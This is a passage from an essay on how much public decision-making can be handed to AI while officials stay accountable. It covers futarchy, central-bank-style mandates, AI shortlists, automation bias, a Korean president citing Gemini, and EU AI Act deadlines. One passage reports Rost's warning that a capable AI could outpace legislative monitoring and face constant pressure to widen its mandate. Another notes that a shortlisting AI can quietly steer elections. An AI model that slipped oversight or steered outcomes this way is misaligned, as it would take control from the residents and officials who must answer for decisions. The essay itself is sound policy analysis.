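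| Habermas machine | Preference for its statements | Researchers, who chose the questions | Roughly, until criticism gave minorities more weight | Criticism changed the draft; the statement bound nobody |
| Collective Constitutional AI | The model's bias and ability | Participants, within Anthropic's framework | Among the participants only | Anthropic decided what to keep |
| Habermolt | Similarity of opinions, quality of statements | Whoever started the discussion | One agent per user | Users could correct or withdraw their agent's opinion, but not replace the site's operators |
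| Staged votes | Trust, understanding, feeling heard | Researchers | None, since votes had no effect | None over the outcome |

The sharing rule comes closest to passing, because players had tried both options and their votes affected what they played next. But they could not propose a rule of their own. Habermolt does best on correction, though each user controls only one agent among many and not the method that combines them.

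Most of these systems were never presented as having authority over anyone, so failing a test is no criticism of the experiments. The failure does become a criticism if a council cites 56 percent approval of an AI's statement as permission to act on it. Participants in such a study say which text they prefer. Neither they nor the residents outside the sample agree to be bound by it.

The surveys have the same limit. Even if 90 percent of a country wanted AI in parliament, they would not have chosen a particular system, its instructions or the people who maintain it. Participants in Nepal's Discord poll at least chose a particular person, and the whole country voted in an election six months later. A town that wanted an AI to set its water price could hold a referendum on a specific system with published instructions, and fix a date for a second vote on whether to keep it.

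## Which decisions can be left to AI while officials stay answerable to the public?

A town could vote in a referendum to let an AI set the price of water, but it would still have to decide which of the water authority's other decisions to hand over. It could set the goals and let experts or machines choose the means, delegate a task under a legal mandate, have an AI write a shortlist, or have it advise an official who decides. Each arrangement is meant to give the town the AI's competence while still letting residents hold someone accountable.

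### Vote on values, bet on beliefs

The economist Robin Hanson has worked out the division between ends and means in unusual detail. In his system, futarchy, people vote on values and bet on beliefs. Elected representatives define a measure of how well the country is doing, and betting markets decide which policies would raise it. In the town, it would work like this:

1. The council adopts an index of the town's welfare, which might combine lead exposure and water bills, and sets a date five years ahead for measuring it.
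2. Someone proposes a policy, such as replacing every lead pipe now.
3. Two markets open, and both trade a contract that will pay $1 for every point on the index in five years. In one market the trades count only if the town adopts the plan, and in the other only if it doesn't. Traders get their money back if their market's condition fails.
4. If the contract costs $64 in the first market and $58 in the second, traders expect the plan to add six points, so it becomes law.
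5. Five years later, the town measures the index and pays whoever holds the contracts that count.

People who know about pipes can make money by correcting a wrong price. An AI could trade too, without anyone certifying its competence first, because a system that forecast badly would lose its stake. But if most traders relied on the same few models, the price would mostly reflect a single opinion.

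The prices can also mislead. Suppose traders expect the town to adopt the plan only if an inspection finds the pipes in terrible condition. The contract will then be cheap in the first market even if the plan would help, because terrible pipes lower the index. The town could avoid this by deciding a few proposals by lottery and honoring only the bets on those, since the lottery's result doesn't depend on the condition of the pipes.

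A deeper objection is that people also care about how a goal is reached. The fastest way to replace the pipes might involve forcing entry into homes or digging up a cemetery, and residents could object to either even if the index rose. Futarchy would handle this by including everything people care about in the index. But residents would then have to foresee the methods that might be used and give each concern a weight, and the choice of weights can determine the outcome.

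Suppose the index gains a point for every 100 homes with new pipes and loses a point for every $10 added to the average annual bill. Immediate replacement reaches 3,000 homes in five years and adds $150, so it scores 30 − 15 = 15. The ten-year plan reaches 1,500 homes and adds $60, so it scores 15 − 6 = 9. If the index loses a point for every $5 instead, immediate replacement scores 0 and the ten-year plan scores 3. Even if the market forecast perfectly both times, whoever set the weight on bills would have decided between the two plans.

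### A mandate, as for a central bank

Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, argues in *Unelected Power* (2018) that a legislature may give power to officials whom voters can't remove if politicians can't be trusted to stick to a goal that the public shares. For example, politicians may want low inflation but still be tempted to cut interest rates before an election. The need for expertise is not enough to justify independence, because a government can hire experts as advisers.

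He also requires that the legislature be able to state the goal clearly and monitor progress toward it. The public's preferences must be fairly settled, and there must be good reason to expect the agency's tools to work. The agency must not make big choices about values or about who gains and who loses. Finally, the public must be able to give the agency's leaders enough esteem that they will want to stick to their mission to protect their reputations.

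The budget for pipe maintenance might be suitable to leave to AI. A council is tempted to keep bills low before an election and let the pipes decay, so it could tell an AI to set aside whatever money keeps bursts below a stated limit. Choosing which streets get new pipes first would not be suitable, because that choice decides who gains. Nor would a twenty-year plan for the pipes, because nobody could be confident in advance that it would work.

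Two of Tucker's conditions, monitoring and a limited mandate, are hard for any AI to meet. Rost warns that a far more capable system would understand the legislature better than the legislature understood it. Rost also expects constant pressure to widen such a system's mandate, because there would always be another task it could do better than people. An expiry date would at least force the council to reconsider the mandate.

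An AI also has no reputation to protect. A central banker with a fixed term can refuse a minister's improper request, or resign and explain why. Anyone with access to an AI's instructions could change them overnight, and its supplier could replace the model. So an AI doesn't protect the town from the town's politicians unless the law restricts who may change the system and requires them to publish every change. The town would do better to give the mandate to a board of people and let them use the AI, so that someone has to testify if the water system fails.

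AI could also help elected leaders carry out their mandate by strengthening their control over hundreds of agencies. An article in Lawfare discusses the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's idea of "TrumpGPT", a model trained on the president's views that federal employees could consult about, say, whether an email follows presidential guidance. But employees would be following a prediction of what the president thinks, perhaps on questions the president had never considered, and some might follow it where they would once have refused an improper order.

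### Who writes the shortlist

Suppose the water authority's twelve applicants differ only in how long they would take to replace the lead pipes, from two years for the fastest to 24 for the slowest, in two-year steps. Between any two candidates, a majority of residents prefers the one closer to ten years. If all twelve stand and the vote compares them in pairs, the ten-year candidate wins. If an AI first cuts the list to the candidates who would take 20, 22 and 24 years, residents elect the 20-year candidate in a free and accurately counted vote.

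Whoever writes a three-name list can make any applicant win, except the majority's two least favorites, by adding two candidates the majority likes less. Longer lists give the writer less power.

| Names on the list | Applicants, out of twelve, whom the list's writer could make win |
|---|---|
| 1 | 12 |
| 2 | 11 |
| 3 | 10 |
| 6 | 7 |
| 12 | 1 |

An AI can steer the election by accident. If its score rewards experience at large utilities, and managers from large utilities tend to replace pipes slowly, it will favor candidates who would replace pipes slowly. The town could detect this only by keeping records of whom the AI excluded. Suppose four of the twelve applicants would start with the poorest streets. A random draw of three names would leave out all four about 25 percent of the time (56 of the 220 possible lists), so one such list is weak evidence of bias. Four such lists in a row would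 happen by chance only about 0.4 percent of the time.

At a confirmation hearing, the council can only accept or reject a single candidate. The economist Thomas Romer and the political scientist Howard Rosenthal showed in 1978 that the power of whoever makes such a proposal depends on what happens if the voters reject it. If rejection leaves the job empty and the pipes untouched, a council that wants the work done in ten years will accept even the candidate who would take 24. If a deputy who would take twelve years runs the authority in the meantime, the council can reject that candidate and wait for someone better. The town could weaken the AI's influence over either process by letting residents add an excluded applicant by petition.

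### Does the person in charge catch the mistakes?

Automation bias is the tendency to trust an automated system over other evidence, or to stop looking for other evidence. In 1999 the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick asked students to monitor instruments in a simulated flight and gave some of them an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid missed an event, students who had it noticed the event 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students without it.

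Evidence on how readily government officials overrule software is mixed. From 2014, Polish job centers used software to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined the help they could get. Clerks could change the result but did so in only 0.58 percent of cases. They had little time, and some feared trouble with their supervisors. By contrast, when a fault caused software at a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, to display some wrong risk scores, Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova found in 2020 that call workers were less likely to follow recommendations based on those scores. The workers had the caller's account and other records to compare with the score.

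Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands and found that people deferred no more to an algorithm than to a human expert. In one experiment, participants followed advice more readily when it fit ethnic stereotypes. This pattern did not reappear among 1,345 civil servants. The researchers tested them soon after a scandal in which the Dutch tax authority, partly relying on an algorithm, wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud. The scandal may have made officials more careful.

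Even a careful reviewer can add more errors to an AI's decisions than they remove. Suppose an AI decides appeals against water bills and gets five in 100 wrong. A reviewer catches 60 percent of its mistakes but overturns 5 percent of its correct decisions. That leaves 2 of the original errors and adds 4.75 new ones, for a total of 6.75. If the AI gets 20 in 100 wrong, the same reviewer reduces the errors to 12. A 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, found that people working with an AI did worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone, and that the losses came when the AI was better than the people.

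As AI improves, the case for human review will depend less on accuracy and more on having someone who can answer for the decision. That person needs enough time and information to reach a different conclusion. Ben Green (2022) studied 41 policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms. He concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies ask, and that requiring oversight makes faulty systems look acceptable. He wants agencies to show that oversight works before they rely on it. A town could test its reviewers by adding cases with known errors to their caseload and publishing how many of the errors they catch.

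### Presidents who ask a chatbot

On October 21, 2026, South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, posted on X an answer from Google's chatbot Gemini under the heading "I asked Gemini". Yi (2026), in *Why Gemini is at the center of Korean politics*, explains that Lee had called for the heads of two new bodies, the Serious Crimes Investigation Agency and the Prosecution Service, to attend cabinet meetings. Opponents argued that this threatened the neutrality of an agency that might have to investigate the president.

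Gemini answered that excluding the two heads would contradict the Government Organization Act, which places their agencies under the president. According to the Korean newspaper report *국정현안 ‘AI답변’ 근거 삼은 李대통령… 적절성 지적* (이, 2026), the answer also called the objection sophistry, and critics asked why President Lee had cited a private company's AI instead of an official legal review.

Opposition politicians then asked Gemini their own questions. Kim Jae-won and Na Kyung-won, both of the People Power Party, got similar warnings that attendance could make the investigators look less independent. Na accused Lee of obtaining "a biased answer through a biased question". Another lawmaker, Lee Jun-seok, asked "why not just replace the president with Gemini?"

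These answers conflict less than the politicians suggested. A president can have legal authority over an agency and still damage public trust by using it. Anyone can check the legal point by reading the statute, so citing a chatbot adds little. Gemini cannot settle for the country whether the damage to trust matters more, because that is a judgment about aims. Lee's office said he had only checked facts about the law, but a reply that calls the other side's argument sophistry goes well beyond checking facts.

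In the United States, President Donald Trump has said that he uses AI but not how. When reporters asked, he replied, "Well, I don't want to tell you that" (Han, 2026, *Lee showed how he uses AI. Trump isn't telling*). Lee's approach seems better for accountability, since his opponents could test the answer within days. If only leaders who disclose their use of AI are criticized, others will learn to keep quiet. Judges face the same temptation, and Schneier on Security's *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) notes that a judge who consults an AI may have no duty to say so.

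A useful rule would require leaders who cite a chatbot to publish the whole exchange, including the question. That would answer Na's complaint, but one exchange may not be enough, because chatbots can answer the same question differently each time. In an interview about the dispute, *Can a president consult an AI oracle?* (Bryson 2026), the computer scientist Joanna Bryson adds that the sources a chatbot lists may not be what produced its answer, so somebody has to read them. Bryson sometimes tries several independent models, preferably from different countries. This is sensible, though different companies' models share many errors.

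### The arrangements under the four tests

| Arrangement | Who sets the aims | Equal say | Contesting decisions | Removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Futarchy | The council, through the index | One vote each for the council, but richer traders can move prices more | Objectors can bet against a price, but it comes without reasons | Voters can replace the council, but no official chose the policy |
| AI used by a board with a mandate | The council, in the mandate | Only through the council | Hearings and courts, if the board can explain the results | The council can dismiss the board for breaking the mandate, or end it |
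| AI shortlist, then a vote | Partly whoever designs the score | One vote each, among the names left | Weak, unless excluded applicants can appeal | At the next election, from a new list |
| AI advice to an elected official | The official and the voters | One vote each for the official | An appeal, if someone has time to reconsider | At the next election |

The board's mandate suits tasks with an agreed goal, quick results and reversible mistakes. An AI could adjust water pressure, schedule repairs and flag suspicious samples without asking each time, provided the staff can still run the system by hand. It could only advise on prices and on which streets come first, because residents need someone they can hold responsible for those choices.

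### What the law requires in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act imposes its heaviest duties on uses it classes as high-risk. According to a summary by the software company INNOQ, these include recruitment, promotion, dismissal, performance monitoring, safety components in the water supply, and AI intended to influence elections. The Act requires human oversight of these uses, and overseers must be able to recognize automation bias. Most of these duties do not apply yet.

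In July 2026 the EU postponed them in a law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities as reasons. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed two deadlines and had published only one of the standards. The legal text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) and the overview in the European Commission's *AI Act* give these dates:

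| Rule | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Bans on harmful manipulation, social scoring and emotion recognition at work | In force since February 2025 |
| AI literacy | In force, but employers need only support staff learning, not guarantee any level of it |
| Marking of AI-generated text, images, audio and video | In force; older systems had until December 2, 2026 |
| High-risk duties for hiring, promotion and election tools | Delayed from August 2026 to December 2, 2027 |
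| High-risk systems that public authorities already use by then | Until August 2, 2030, unless the design changes significantly |

A ministry that starts scoring its officials with software in November 2027 could therefore have almost three years before the high-risk duties apply. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo complains that the changes are mostly cosmetic and only buy time. Raposo mainly worries that the Act overregulates, but the delay also hurts people denied promotion because of such software.

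Since 2018 the EU's data protection regulation has given applicants some protection by restricting decisions that significantly affect people and are based solely on automated processing. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself count as such a decision if lenders rely heavily on it. An AI's shortlist might count too, if nobody looks at the applicants it rejected.

The AI Act exempts tools on its high-risk list if they do not materially influence a decision. The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* classifies software that assigns cases to judges by specialty, workload and holidays as administrative, but software that drafts judgments as high-risk, even though a judge makes the final decision. By the same reasoning, a tool that finds available panel members would be treated very differently from one that recommends whom to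 promote.

The Commission's examples of high-risk AI systems in elections include chatbots that promote a candidate and applications that match voters with parties. A chatbot that neutrally tells voters when and where to vote is not high-risk. The status of general-purpose chatbots is less clear. European Partnership for Democracy's *Intentionality Unlocked* reads the draft guidelines as covering chatbots without safeguards against giving voting advice, and asks the Commission to say so more plainly in the final version, due by the end of 2026. On that reading, the rules could apply to a chatbot that recommended a candidate to a European voter, as ChatGPT did for users in Nepal.

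None of these rules would clearly cover a president who asks a chatbot about the law or whom to appoint as prime minister, because the president is not acting as a voter or an ordinary employer. The United States relies mostly on older discrimination law and state and local rules. New York City, for example, has required independent bias audits of automated hiring and promotion tools since 2023.

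### Regulating for legitimacy

Most of these rules address risk. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) argues that law should also enable people to recognize an AI's power as rightful. Even if a system performs well, the public may still ask who gave anyone the right to use it. Abiri proposes three principles. Integration means institutions the public already accepts as authoritative should make the rules for AI. Familiarity means explaining those rules in forms local people recognize. Contestation means an impartial second look at decisions. In practice, this would include a public log of changes, plain-language letters giving reasons, deadlines for appeals, and remedies that fix a bad rule as well as a bad result.

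Abiri cites a 2024 memorandum from the White House budget office as an example of such safeguards for federal agencies. The Trump administration replaced it in April 2025, but for high-impact uses of AI the new memorandum still requires human oversight and a way to appeal.

Abiri is concerned with perceived legitimacy, which can be misplaced. Participants in the staged votes, for example, trusted a result that ignored their ballots. Familiar explanations alone could make an unaccountable system more acceptable. Integration and contestation are harder to fake because they need an institution with the power to change the system.

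In Abiri's example, Meta tried to supply such an institution itself by creating the Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews the company's decisions about what people may post. Abiri argues that the board can help justify how Meta uses its power but cannot justify Meta having that power. Similarly, the company that supplied the town's AI could run an excellent appeals service, but residents would still not have authorized the company to decide how much a child's lead exposure should count against a lower bill. The council would have to set that weight itself, in public, before the system went into use.
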